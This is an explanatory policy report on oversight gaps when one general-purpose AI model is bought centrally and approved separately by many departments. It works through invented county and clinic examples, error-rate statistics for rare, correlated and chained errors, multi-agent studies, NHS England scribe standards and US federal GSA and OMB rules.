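# Oversight gaps when one general-purpose AI model is approved separately by each unit that uses it

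## One purchase, many approvals

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task, and its maker sells it to many customers. Most such models are large language models, which learn from very large collections of text and can then summarise, draft, translate, answer questions or write code. Under the EU AI Act, a model is general-purpose when it shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and fits into a variety of other systems. Recital 99 of the Act gives large generative models as the typical example.

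Organisations often buy these models ready-made. The Open Contracting Partnership, which advises governments on buying, reports that most of the public-sector AI acquisitions it hears about are off-the-shelf purchases. These increasingly go through central purchasing, where one body buys or licenses the model on behalf of many others. A ministry, a hospital group or a company may then hold a single contract while dozens of its departments decide separately how to use the model. Where each decision gets its own review, the reviewers judge only one intended use in one department. Every approval can be sound and still leave nobody watching for failures that are barely visible in any one department or that arise between departments.

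### The chain of parties

The vendor builds and trains the model, and a cloud company often hosts it and resells access. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, give the example of Mistral Large, which Mistral built and Microsoft hosts on Azure. The central purchaser signs the contract. The deploying units, which may be departments, clinics or local offices, choose to use the model for their own work, and their staff are the end users who type in requests and read the results. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, add the recipient: the patient or claimant who feels the effect of an output but had no part in producing it. A single company can fill several of these roles, as OpenAI does when it develops the models behind ChatGPT, hosts them and supplies the application.

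Reed and colleagues observe that vendors know the limits and common faults of their models but not how customers will use them. Users, who know their own work, may never hear of faults that someone further up the supply chain has already found. Suppliers may keep a risk to themselves, most likely for commercial reasons, or may not know that they have created it. A risk may also come from how two suppliers' technologies interact, and then it appears only once the system is in use. Jennifer Cobbe and colleagues wrote in 2023 of an "accountability horizon", which *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) explains as the limited view each party has beyond the companies it has contracts with.

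The instructions given to a model are among the things an approving unit cannot fully see. An organisation can place a system prompt, a standing set of instructions, ahead of whatever the user types. Every organisation in the chain can add its own and so change the model's behaviour significantly, according to *Position is Power* (2025), but each can see only the instructions it wrote.

Even a model's prompts and outputs may be visible to one party and hidden from another. Microsoft tells customers of its Foundry cloud service that their prompts and outputs are not available to OpenAI or to the other vendors whose models it runs under the same terms. Under those terms, a vendor cannot study how its model performs in a customer's offices, even if it wants to. Bedrock, the service that Amazon's cloud business AWS offers for running other companies' models, has one setting that keeps no record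 and shares nothing. Another setting lets Amazon share prompts and outputs with the vendor, and certain models require that setting. The research firm Securosis, in *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock* (2026), objected that regulated companies had chosen Bedrock because vendors never saw their data. The privacy complaint is fair, but a vendor cannot find a fault in data it cannot see, so it is hard to reconcile privacy with oversight.

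### One model in an invented county

In an invented example, a county authority runs social services, a benefits office and a group of clinics, and its purchasing office licenses one model for all of them. The county's IT staff check security once, and its lawyers settle the contract once. Over the following year, social services approves the model for summarising case files, the benefits office for drafting letters to claimants, and the clinics for helping clinicians find and condense information in patient records. Each set of reviewers asks sensible questions and relies on others to ask the rest.

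| Review | What the reviewers ask | What they take for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Security check (IT staff, once) | Where does the data go? Who can log in? Has an independent auditor examined the vendor's controls? | Each department will test whether the answers are good enough for its work |
| Contract (purchasing office, once) | What does it cost? Who owns the data? Who pays if something goes wrong? | Departments will speak up when the service fails them |
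| Summarising case files (social services) | Do summaries of sample files keep the facts that a social worker needs? | The model will go on behaving as it did in the trial |
| Drafting letters (benefits office) | Are the rules and dates right, and the wording clear? Does an officer read each letter before it goes out? | The case summary behind the letter is correct |
| Helping clinicians (clinics) | What could harm a patient? Will the clinician check the answer against the record? | The vendor's safety documents are complete, and people who knew the facts wrote the record |

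Real contracts put some of these assumptions in doubt. OpenAI's agreement for sales to US agencies through resellers, in the version with a federal approval date of April 30, 2026, makes the customer solely responsible for "evaluating the accuracy and appropriateness of Output for Customer's use case". OpenAI warrants that the service will match its documentation, but expressly does not guarantee that content will be accurate or that anyone will correct defects. Once a year the customer may ask for the latest independent audit, but that audit covers security policies, procedures and controls, not whether the summary of a case file is right. A department head who inferred from the county's approved list that someone had tested the model's answers would be mistaken.

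The belief that the model will stay as it was during the trial has even less support. OpenAI may update the service periodically, and under the agreement it must email the customer only when an update materially reduces functionality. The customer then has five business days to choose to end the agreement. An update that left every function in place but changed which facts a summary tends to drop would probably not trigger the email. If it did, the email would go to the address on the account, which in the county belongs to the purchasing office, not the clinics. The model version, meaning the exact model and settings in service at a given time, can therefore change after all the reviews are complete. OpenAI's standard online contract of May 2025 has the same clauses on accuracy, updates and audits, so they are not unique to government contracts.

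England's health service divides the work more carefully. Its hospitals and practices are adopting ambient scribes, products that listen to a consultation and draft the notes. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* describes a national registry on which suppliers certify themselves. NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete and does not endorse any of the suppliers. Under the standard DCB0129, the supplier writes a clinical safety case, a documented argument that the product is acceptably safe. Each adopting organisation writes its own safety case under a companion standard, DCB0160, along with a hazard log and a monitoring plan. It should also check that the supplier has met its obligations, and collect and analyse performance data independently of the manufacturer.

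In this system, each side at least has a written account of what the other has done. Officials held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers and safety officers between January and July 2025 for NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. All the groups still identified critical gaps, in areas including AI governance, complex interactions between systems, and collaboration across organisations. They also wanted stronger monitoring after a system goes into service.

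### Approving a product and approving a use

Approving a product means judging whether it is safe and does what its maker states, while approving a use means judging whether the product is acceptable for a particular job, given the staff who will use it and the people it will affect. The two judgements are nearly the same for a kettle, because almost everyone uses it to boil water. They differ much more for a general-purpose model, because its maker cannot list everything that customers will do with it.

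Product safety law typically requires the manufacturer to declare an intended purpose and the product to be tested against it. Bertuzzi (2025) remarks in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden* that the concept "sits oddly" with general-purpose systems. Bertuzzi adds that some vendors are already trying to reduce their regulatory exposure by excluding high-risk uses in their acceptable use policies. If a customer goes ahead with such a use anyway, the vendor's testing may never have covered it.

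The scribes show that a product's intended purpose alone can determine whether it is regulated as a medical device. In July 2026 NHS England and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the British regulator of medical devices, wrote jointly to hospital executives. According to NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), some products that only transcribe and summarise conversations, draft correspondence or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review are not medical devices, while products intended to support diagnosis or treatment are. The distinction does not depend on the underlying model, so the same model could be used in both kinds of product. A fault in that model would then fall under device regulation in one clinic but not in another.

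### The case for local review

The main reason to let departments judge their own uses is that risk depends on the use. Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, a policy analysis of US federal practice, points out that the harms of a tool that supports clinical decisions differ from those of a tool for administering benefits, policing or protecting workers. A clumsy sentence in an internal summary wastes a few seconds of the reader's time, but in a dosage instruction it could injure someone. A central office that set one standard for both would either burden the harmless use or allow the dangerous one.

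Local staff also know things that a central reviewer would have to discover. NHS England warns that scribes may cope less well with some accents and dialects, with speech disorders, and with people who speak English as a second language. Staff at a practice know who their patients are, which record system the notes must enter, and how rushed clinicians are when they check them. Even a longer central test could not fully predict what happens after release because, as Stein and colleagues argue, effects depend on how a system interacts with people and with other tools.

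Separate approval can also be faster. If the county's clinics had to wait for a single committee to review every department's proposals, some would give up, and some staff would probably use unapproved tools on their own phones. Langevin suggests that the current US rules may leave more to each agency to avoid central compliance work that could slow deployment.

Langevin objects that differences in risk do not justify differences in procedure. Well-funded agencies can build proper reviews, while small ones, including some whose tools affect poor people most, may struggle to. This is a strong argument against leaving departments without support, though a county could lend them staff and templates without ending local approval. But the arguments for local review only address who should decide before a use begins. A clinic's knowledge of accents and record systems does not help it learn that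 eleven other clinics have had the same trouble.

### Two kinds of failure between the reviews

An aggregate failure is visible only when someone combines results from many units. Suppose the county's benefits office has forty branches, and the model occasionally tells claimants they have 30 days to appeal when the rule allows 28. In each branch, an officer catches one such letter in a year and corrects it as if it were a typing error. Someone who saw all forty corrections would suspect a fault in the model, but each branch sees only one. Other letters will have gone out uncorrected, and claimants who relied on them may have missed the deadline to appeal.

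A cross-context failure arises because the same model is used in several places whose outputs or effects meet. Suppose a man's daughter used to look after his medicines but has since moved away. Both facts are in his case file, but the model's summary for social services keeps only the first. The benefits office uses the model to draft a letter from that summary, and the letter names the daughter as his carer. Copies of both documents reach the clinic, where a doctor asks the model whether anyone at home supervises the man's medicines. It answers that his daughter does, according to both documents, and the doctor arranges no help. The letter and the answer were both faithful to their sources, so reviewers of the letters or of the clinical tool could have tested their own use thoroughly without finding anything wrong. The reviewers of the summaries had no reason to expect a doctor to rely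 on one.

*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a similar mechanism inside a single application. In its hypothetical example, an employee tells a company's support chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". One component retrieves the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, another classifies the exchange as a mental health crisis, and a third writes a therapeutic reply. The employee ends up with a formal report on file over a moment of stress. Neumann and Singh conclude that auditors who examine components one at a time will miss such effects. They make a conceptual argument and do not measure how often these effects occur.

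### Three questions for every case

Responsibility is hard to assign in such cases, partly because the party that knows about a fault is often not the party that can correct it. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, who argue that coherent accountability requires one party to have both knowledge and control at the same time. When different parties have them, there has to be a way for the knowledge to reach the party with control. Three questions follow, and they apply to both real and invented failures.

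A party could see the failure if it held records that showed it, even if nobody looked at them. For the appeal letters, no branch held such records. The cloud company may hold all the letters without knowing the appeal rule. The vendor may hold none of them, or may hold them under a single customer's name, because OpenAI lets a customer's affiliates share one account and one identifier. The county could have seen the pattern if it had collected the corrections, but its reviews did not require it to.

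In England, the manufacturer of a medical device must by law report serious incidents to the MHRA, whereas NHS England says organisations that use the device are "encouraged" to report safety concerns. The manufacturer's duty does not cover an AI scribe that does not count as a device, although hospitals can still record an incident in their local systems, which feed a national service for learning from patient safety events. OpenAI's agreement requires customers to give prompt notice of unauthorised access to the account, but not of wrong answers.

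Each party has a different power to stop or change the model. A branch manager can stop using it for letters in one branch. The purchasing office can end the contract, but that would also take the model away from the clinics and social services, where it may be working well. OpenAI can suspend a US agency's access only when the law requires it or to deal with a security emergency, and widespread date errors would meet neither condition. Only the vendor can change the model itself, and any change reaches every customer, including those whose reviewers approved the earlier version. The July 2026 letter on scribes advises NHS organisations to secure contractual rights to monitor performance and manage changes, "including at AI model update milestones". A hospital with such rights has some say over a new version before its clinicians use it.

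## Why each unit can miss a failure that the whole would show

A department that keeps careful records can still miss a failure if it uses the model too seldom for the failure to show. One remedy is to pool reports or usage data from many units so that one body can analyse them together. Pooling works well for rare errors but less well for errors that affect many units at once, because pooled reports usually reveal these only after the damage is done. It hardly works at all for errors that one unit passes to another, which somebody has to look for by testing the units together.

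### Errors too rare for one unit

In an invented example, 200 clinics share one model, and each uses it 2,000 times a month. One use in 10,000 produces a harmful error. Then the vendor updates the model, and the rate rises to 3 in 10,000.

The expected number of errors is the number of uses multiplied by the error rate. One clinic can expect 0.2 errors a month before the update and 0.6 after it, or roughly one every five months and then one every seven weeks. Together, the 200 clinics use the model 400,000 times a month, so they can expect 40 errors a month before the update and 120 after it.

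Actual counts vary around these averages. If errors occur independently, the count follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of seeing no errors is e^−m, where m is the expected number. In the first month after the update, 55% of the clinics would still have no harmful errors, compared with 82% in an ordinary month.

Each clinic could set an alarm to sound at two errors in a month. In the month after the update, the alarm would sound in about 12% of clinics. In an ordinary month it would sound in nearly 2%, or three or four of the 200 clinics, and a manager could not tell these false alarms from real ones. An alarm set at 60 errors across all the clinics combined would go off by chance less than once in 30 years and would almost certainly sound in the first month after the update.

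If no errors have been seen in n uses, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. This is called the rule of three. If the true error rate is p, the chance of getting through n uses without an error is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing medical evidence, gives the rule for samples larger than 30. It also tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for harm, since the rule assumes that an event would have been noticed.

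A clinic that sees no failures in a month of 2,000 uses could still have a failure rate of 15 in 10,000, five times the updated model's rate. Ruling out a rate of 3 in 10,000 would take 10,000 uses without a failure, or five months. Even if the update had changed nothing, the clinic would have only a 37% chance of seeing no failures in that many uses. The 200 clinics together make 10,000 uses in less than a day. Trials before approval are usually much smaller, and a reviewer who finds no errors in 300 sample outputs has ruled out only error rates above about 1 in 100.

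So far the example has assumed that staff notice and record every harmful error. Suppose instead that they report 5% of them.

| What someone can count | Expected per month before the update | Expected per month after it | Chance of a month with none, after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clinic, if staff notice every error | 0.2 | 0.6 | 55% |
| All 200 clinics, if staff notice every error | 40 | 120 | practically zero |
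| One clinic, if staff report 5% | 0.01 | 0.03 | 97% |
| All 200 clinics, if staff report 5% | 2 | 6 | 0.2% |

The pool receives an average of two reports a month before the update and six after it. An alarm set to go off at six reports in a month would have only about a 55% chance of catching the change in the first month. The chance would rise to 80% by the end of the second month, but by then the model would have made about 240 harmful errors. Lowering the threshold to four reports would raise the first-month chance to 85%, but false alarms would come about every seven months instead of every five years. That is tolerable if each false alarm takes up two days of an analyst's time, but probably not if it takes the model away from 200 clinics.

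Low reporting also makes a rise harder to interpret. Reports would also triple if the clinics tripled their use of the model, so a pool needs a denominator, the number of uses. They might also triple because a news story made staff look harder for failures. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, warn that monitoring one group of patients more closely can make a drug look more harmful than it is. A jump from two reports to six is therefore a signal, a pattern that warrants investigation but does not prove a cause.

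### Errors that strike many units at once

Correlated errors affect many units on the same inputs, or at the same time, because the units share a model. Suppose a rule on benefits changes, and 200 offices each use the model to draft a letter applying the new rule. Let N be the number of offices, p the chance that any one letter is wrong, and r the correlation between the errors of any two offices. If r is 0, an error in one office does not change the chance of an error in another, and if r is 1, the offices are always right or wrong together.

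The expected number of wrong letters is Np, whatever the value of r. The variance, which measures how widely the number swings around that average, is

Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

Each office adds p(1 − p) to the variance on its own, plus rp(1 − p) for each of the N − 1 other offices. With 200 offices, each office adds 199 of these correlation terms, so even a weak correlation matters.

With N = 200 and p = 0.01, the average is two wrong letters per rule change. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is 1.4 when r is 0, already 4.7 when r is 0.05, and about 14 when r is 0.5.

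Many patterns of error have a correlation of 0.5. In one of them, the offices err independently on half of all rule changes, and on the other half they all produce the same answer, which is wrong 1% of the time. One rule change in 200 then makes all 200 letters wrong. If all errors were independent, even ten or more wrong letters would occur only about once in 25,000 rule changes. But 56% of rule changes produce no wrong letters when errors are correlated, against 13% when they are independent, so an official who judged the model by how often it made no errors would prefer the arrangement with the greater risk of mass error.

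A correlation of 0.5 is within the range researchers have measured. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which tested models that check product descriptions, the same model's errors under different prompts had an average correlation of 0.53. Those prompts all posed the same task on the same items, so the correlation would probably be lower between offices that do different work. But rewording the instructions may not lower it much. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found that the style of prompt made almost no difference to which tests AI-written programs failed together.

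The term in square brackets can also be used to calculate how much independent evidence a group provides. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) divides the number of models on a judging panel by this term to get the number of independent judges they are worth. By the same calculation, 200 offices with r = 0.5 are worth about two independent ones. A purchaser who was reassured by 200 satisfied offices would therefore have far less evidence than it seemed.

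No office can learn r from its own tests, because r describes pairs of offices. An office that tries the model on 1,000 sample letters and finds ten wrong has a reasonable estimate of p, but not of r. Sending all 200 offices' error rates to the purchaser would not help, because every rate would be about 1% whether the standard deviation was 1.4 or 14. To estimate r, someone has to compare different offices' results on the same cases. If two offices test the same 1,000 cases, the expected number that both get wrong is 0.1 if their errors are independent and about five if r = 0.5, so a joint test of modest size can expose a strong correlation.

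*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an unusually clear case of this difference between individual and joint behaviour. Groups of nine AI agents, all running on one model and reading the same record, had to share out capacity to complete up to eight jobs. Each agent's prompt contained a number, which was the same for all nine agents in some groups and different for each agent in others. Across the whole experiment, both arrangements used the same set of prompts. Agents running on the model Sol chose the option labelled A 160 times out of 216 when the group had a common number, and 158 times when the numbers differed. Yet average completions rose from 5.12 jobs with a common number to 7.25 with different numbers. Testing the agents one at a time would have revealed almost no difference between the two arrangements.

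Engineers met the same problem long before language models. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes an experiment in which 27 students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random cases. By the rule of three, passing all 200 is still consistent with a failure rate as high as 1.5%, and the worst program later failed on just under 1% of cases.

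Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on the same million cases. Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates. On two cases, eight programs failed together. The separate acceptance tests could not have shown these shared failures, since no two programs had been tested on the same 200 cases.

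Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Forty-eight programs passed the 200-case screening, and in the million-case test two or more failed together 429 times, against 115 expected. Variety still reduced failures, from an average of 387 to 131 when three programs voted on each answer. The programs came from a mixture of models, so the result is limited evidence of how closely the errors of units sharing one model would coincide.

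Joint testing also has limits. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when lives depend on extremely low failure rates, experiments cannot justify the assumption that separate programs fail independently. Part of the difficulty is the amount of testing required. By the rule of three, it would take about 30 million cases without a joint failure to rule out a joint failure rate of one in ten million.

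Pooled reports can reveal a correlated failure after it happens, as long as each report includes the date, the model version and the kind of case. Two hundred complaints about the same rule in the same week would be hard to overlook. If the reports contain only "incorrect letter", they may show that errors rose that month but not why.

### Errors that pass from one unit to another

Chained errors arise when one unit drafts with the model and another unit uses the same model to check the draft. In another invented example, a benefits office uses the model to draft 10,000 letters, and 200 of them (2%) contain an error. A separate audit team checks every letter with the model. Before approving this use, the team planted errors in sample letters, and the model caught 90% of them. If it caught the same share of the real errors, 20 wrong letters would get through, or 0.2% of the total.

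Now suppose that 120 of the 200 errors come from a blind spot, such as a misreading of the appeal rule, that affects the model both when it drafts and when it checks. The check catches only 20% of those 120 errors and 90% of the other 80. It then misses 96 of the 120 and eight of the 80, so 104 wrong letters go out. That is 1.04% of the letters, five times the calculated share.

The drafting office was right that 2% of its letters had errors, and the audit team was right that the model caught 90% of planted errors. The mistake was combining these figures to get 0.2%, which is valid only if errors in real drafts are as easy to catch as those in the test. The check still removed nearly half of the wrong letters. The harm would come if the office relied on the 0.2% figure and stopped having an officer read the letters.

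Research on models that judge their own output gives some reason to expect shared blind spots. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked six models questions about medical images, then had each model judge in a fresh session whether its own answer was correct. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. Some of that was general leniency, so the researchers also had every model judge wrong answers from all six, without saying which model had produced them. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high when the judge had produced it. At those ratios, a model that accepted half of the other models' errors would accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

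Hiding the draft and having the checking model work out the answer afresh often failed to catch errors when Jin and colleagues tried it. On answers known to be wrong, the model gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79.0% of the time. Repeating the check did not help much either. Over five rounds in which a model revised its answer using its own verdicts, it corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the set of questions. These were small models working on images, and larger models checking letters may well do better. The 71% should therefore not be assumed to hold in a benefits office, but the reason for testing a checker on the drafter's real mistakes applies there too.

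*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when one model grades another, the grader marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same wrong answer. The grader therefore overrates models that are less accurate than itself, especially those from the same provider.

Using a different model for the check can help. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that the mistakes three leading models made as checkers overlapped by an average of only 16.1% in research tasks and 20.6% in coding tasks. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts written by one model. Two fresh reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by it and one by a different model found 56.7%. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest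 outside model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer instead of a different one. Because the errors were planted, the study also doesn't show how often a model overlooks its own mistakes.

Pooled reports are a poor way to find chained errors. When a wrong letter passes the check, both units record a success and nobody files a report. If a claimant complains later, it will probably be to the office that sent the letter, where staff may log a drafting error and never learn that the check had approved the letter. The dependable method is a joint test, in which people find errors in a sample of real drafts and the audit team runs those same drafts through its own set-up. In the example, that test would show the check catching 48% of errors instead of 90%.

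### Separate agents, shared resources

Units can also get in one another's way even when each does its job competently. The risk grows when the model works as an agent, meaning it takes actions through other software, such as booking an appointment or starting a computing job. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested what happens when several people each have their own agent and the agents share something scarce. It compared teams of separate agents with a coordinator, a single agent that served everyone. Some teams could exchange messages and others could not. The study used up to five models in 77 simulated scenarios, normally running each scenario 20 times per arrangement. The researchers chose tasks that a current model could manage for one user.

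In one setting, between four and 16 researchers had jobs to run overnight on a computing budget too small to run them all. Teams of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 agents that could exchange messages achieved 30% of the best possible value, compared with 64% for the coordinator and 7% for teams that could not communicate. Many agents did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16. In a milder setting, where four programmers' agents competed to have code approved before a deadline, teams of Opus 5 agents achieved 81% of the best possible value and the coordinator 92%.

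The clinic setting is closest to the county's problem. When an urgent patient contacted the fully booked clinic, an agent had to move a routine appointment to make room and then rebook the displaced patient. In half the scenarios, the facts that made a case urgent arrived over several calls. In those scenarios, the Opus 5 teams succeeded for 70.2% of patients and the coordinator for 84.6%. For GPT-5.6-sol, an OpenAI model, the figures were 56.9% and 92.6%. When each patient gave all the facts in one call, the gap for GPT-5.6-sol shrank to four points, so a test that used only single-call cases would have missed most of that model's difficulty.

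Missing information explained only some of the failures. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5 teams failed a patient in the scattered scenarios, at least one agent had every relevant fact by the end, but nobody made the booking. More communication did not reliably help either. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams without direct messages did better than teams with them, though all could read shared patient notes. Clear instructions did help. When the researchers told every agent to book urgent patients that day, act on facts that came through other callers and finish the booking before ending the call, Opus 5's success rate across all the clinic scenarios rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%.

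These were simulations, and the researchers built the scenarios to create competition, so the size of the gaps does not predict what would happen in a real clinic. The study also did not isolate the effect of sharing a model. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) examine that effect more directly in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*. They had 50 agents running on a GPT model choose between two roads. When they added one sentence warning that others might follow the same routing tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty, and average travel time rose from 64 to 95 minutes. Any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes if it alone had switched. Two other families of models shifted in the same direction, though without all settling on one road.

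Pooled reports might eventually show that patients were waiting longer, but each clinic would most likely blame a full calendar. Ezaki and colleagues conclude that evaluators should test populations of agents when the agents share resources. Such joint tests can be expensive. Running 74 of the scenarios in *Worse Together* once each, with teams of Opus 5 agents that could exchange messages, used about 3.4 billion tokens, the word fragments that vendors charge for. A county would need far fewer scenarios, but it would need access to several departments' agents at once, which no department's reviewers have.

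## US federal agencies: shared purchasing and separate inventories

The US federal government buys AI much as the invented county does. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles central purchasing, negotiates terms with vendors, and each agency then approves its own uses. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the president's office that writes management rules for agencies, collects a yearly list of those uses. In February 2026, a presidential order to stop using one vendor's models was an unplanned test of how well that list showed where a model was in use.

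### How agencies reach the same model

GSA negotiates government-wide discounts under a programme called OneGov. In September 2026, GSA said these deals had expanded access to AI tools for roughly 3.5 million federal employees. That figure counts everyone with access, whether or not they use the tools. According to Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026), about 500 federal, state and local government organisations use its Claude models.

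GSA's *Buy SI*, a web page for agency buyers on which "SI" means "super intelligence", listed these terms on November 25, 2026:

| Product | Price | Offer ends | Who can buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Enterprise | 40% off tokens | January 2029 | Federal, state, local, territorial and tribal governments |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise | 50% off tokens | December 2028 | Federal, state, local, territorial and tribal governments |
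| Google's Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency | February 2027 | Federal agencies |
| xAI's Grok for Government Teams | $0.42 per agency | March 2027 | Federal agencies |
| Perplexity's Enterprise Pro for Government | $0.25 per agency | March 2027 | Federal agencies |
| GSA's own platform, USAi | Platform fee plus the cost of use | No date given | Federal agencies |

Anthropic's earlier deal cost $1 per user, according to Wilkinson's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026). Billing by the token instead requires someone to meter each agency's use. An article on an AI news site, Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026), reports that OpenAI must also give GSA data on utilisation and cost savings. Such data could help supply the denominator needed to calculate error rates from pooled error reports. Tokens are a rough measure of how often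 a model is used, though, because summarising one long case file can consume as many as writing dozens of short letters. If GSA received only a total for each agency, it could not calculate an error rate for any particular use.

Agencies can also get the same model in several ways. They can buy Claude from Anthropic or a reseller, or build their own tools on it through Amazon's Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI. GSA's *OneGov Agreements* (2026), a list from May, also included discounts on cloud services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A model may therefore enter an agency under its maker's name, under a cloud company's name, or inside a product from a smaller firm that most of the staff using it have not heard of.

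GSA comes closest to a view across agencies through USAi, a shared platform where agencies can try and run models from several vendors. GSA launched it as a free service in August 2025 and began charging in September 2026. Ryan Palmer, who leads AI architecture at GSA, described the alternative as isolated pilots, with agencies "solving the same problems over and over and over again". *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?* (Bracken, 2026) reports that GSA handles purchasing and testing for agencies that join, and that Palmer is working to standardise telemetry, the automatic records of how a system is used and performs.

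In *AI strategies and compliance plan*, GSA's chief AI officer, Whitman (2025), says the USAi console records performance, safety and bias measures for models from different vendors and lets agencies compare them on standard tests. Usage telemetry is meant to reveal drift, bias or unusual behaviour. Whitman mentions sharing lessons between agencies through USAi only as a possibility, if they ask for it.

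These records would be very useful for comparing model versions, but they only cover use through USAi, not through an agency's own ChatGPT contract or a tool it built on Bedrock. Telemetry would also readily show that a model had suddenly started refusing half of all requests, but it could easily miss a wrong appeal deadline in a letter, which would look like any other letter unless someone checked the date.

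### What FedRAMP checks

FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, is a standard security review for cloud services. Assessors check a service against federal security controls on matters such as who can log in, how the provider encrypts and logs data, and how it handles break-ins. The authorisation is Low, Moderate or High, depending on how much damage a breach, tampering or an outage could do. The authorisation does not certify that a model summarises a file correctly or gives the right date in a letter.

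GSA tells agencies that any cloud provider they use must have FedRAMP authorisation or be in the process of getting it. An agency official must then grant an authority to operate (ATO), a formal acceptance of the system's security risk. GSA encourages agencies to build on an ATO that another agency has granted. Many agencies can then use the same security work, which saves each of them months.

Each authorisation covers a service, not the model inside it. The news site FedScoop reported that some AI companies sold to agencies through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud before they had authorisations of their own. In October 2026 Claude had High authorisation through Claude for Government, Bedrock and Vertex AI, while Claude Enterprise was still seeking Moderate. If these services ran the same model version, they would share its faults, whatever their security ratings. A buyer could not tell from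 the ratings whether they ran the same version.

Under OMB's rules, authorising an AI system and reviewing whether the risk of a particular use is acceptable are separate approvals, and neither replaces the other.

### Who decides that a use is high-impact

The main rules on AI use are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memo from OMB director Russell Vought that is usually known as M-25-21 (Vought, 2025). The strictest safeguards apply only to "high-impact" uses, in which the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety, or on certain other interests such as critical infrastructure.

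Each agency decides for itself whether a use of AI is high-impact. Its Chief AI Officer, a post that every agency must fill, sets up the process and keeps a central record of the results. Fifteen categories count as high-impact unless the agency decides otherwise. They include diagnosing patients, deciding whether someone can keep receiving a benefit, hiring federal staff, and translating conversations that directly inform an agency's decision. An official who thinks a use in one of these categories is not high-impact must tell the Chief AI Officer in writing. OMB can ask to see this document, and the Chief AI Officer can reverse the judgement at any time. Vought also tells agencies to let trained officials at the "lowest appropriate level" accept the risk of a use.

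Whether an AI tool is high-impact depends largely on the words "principal basis". Vought notes that a tool can form part of a decision in one of the fifteen categories without being high-impact, if the decision does not rest mainly on its output. For example, if a model summarises disability claims for the officials who decide them, one office might reasonably say that its officials base their decisions on the file and use the summary to find information in it. Another might admit that its officials rarely open the file. Having a human make the final decision does not settle whether the tool is high-impact, because the definition applies with or without human oversight. The same question arises over the chat tools that clinicians use at the Department of Veterans Affairs.

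The test is even harder to apply when a summary reaches another office, which may later base a decision on it, as in the county. If it does, the first office's judgement that the use was low-impact is no longer correct, but nobody has to tell that office.

For high-impact uses, agencies had until April 3, 2026 to put seven minimum practices in place, and they must stop any use that does not comply:

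- test the AI before deployment
- assess its likely impact
- monitor it in use
- train the people who operate it
- provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
- offer affected people a human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate
- give users and the public a way to comment, where appropriate

Some of these practices address weaknesses in the county's reviews. An agency that cannot inspect a model must test it another way, such as by querying it and examining the answers. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the impact assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. The agency must design its monitoring to detect changes to the system after deployment. It must also reassess a use after a "significant modification", which includes an update that makes earlier tests misleading.

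But each agency still has to notice such an update, largely from its own results. An agency that used the model no more often than a clinic in the earlier example could easily find no harmful errors in the month after a bad update, no matter how carefully it looked.

Agencies can be excused from the minimum practices in two ways. A pilot of limited scale and duration is exempt if the Chief AI Officer certifies it and the agency keeps a central record of the certification, though the agency must still apply the practices where it can. The Chief AI Officer can also waive a practice for a particular use after finding that following the practice would increase overall risk or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer cannot delegate this power and must recertify each waiver every year.

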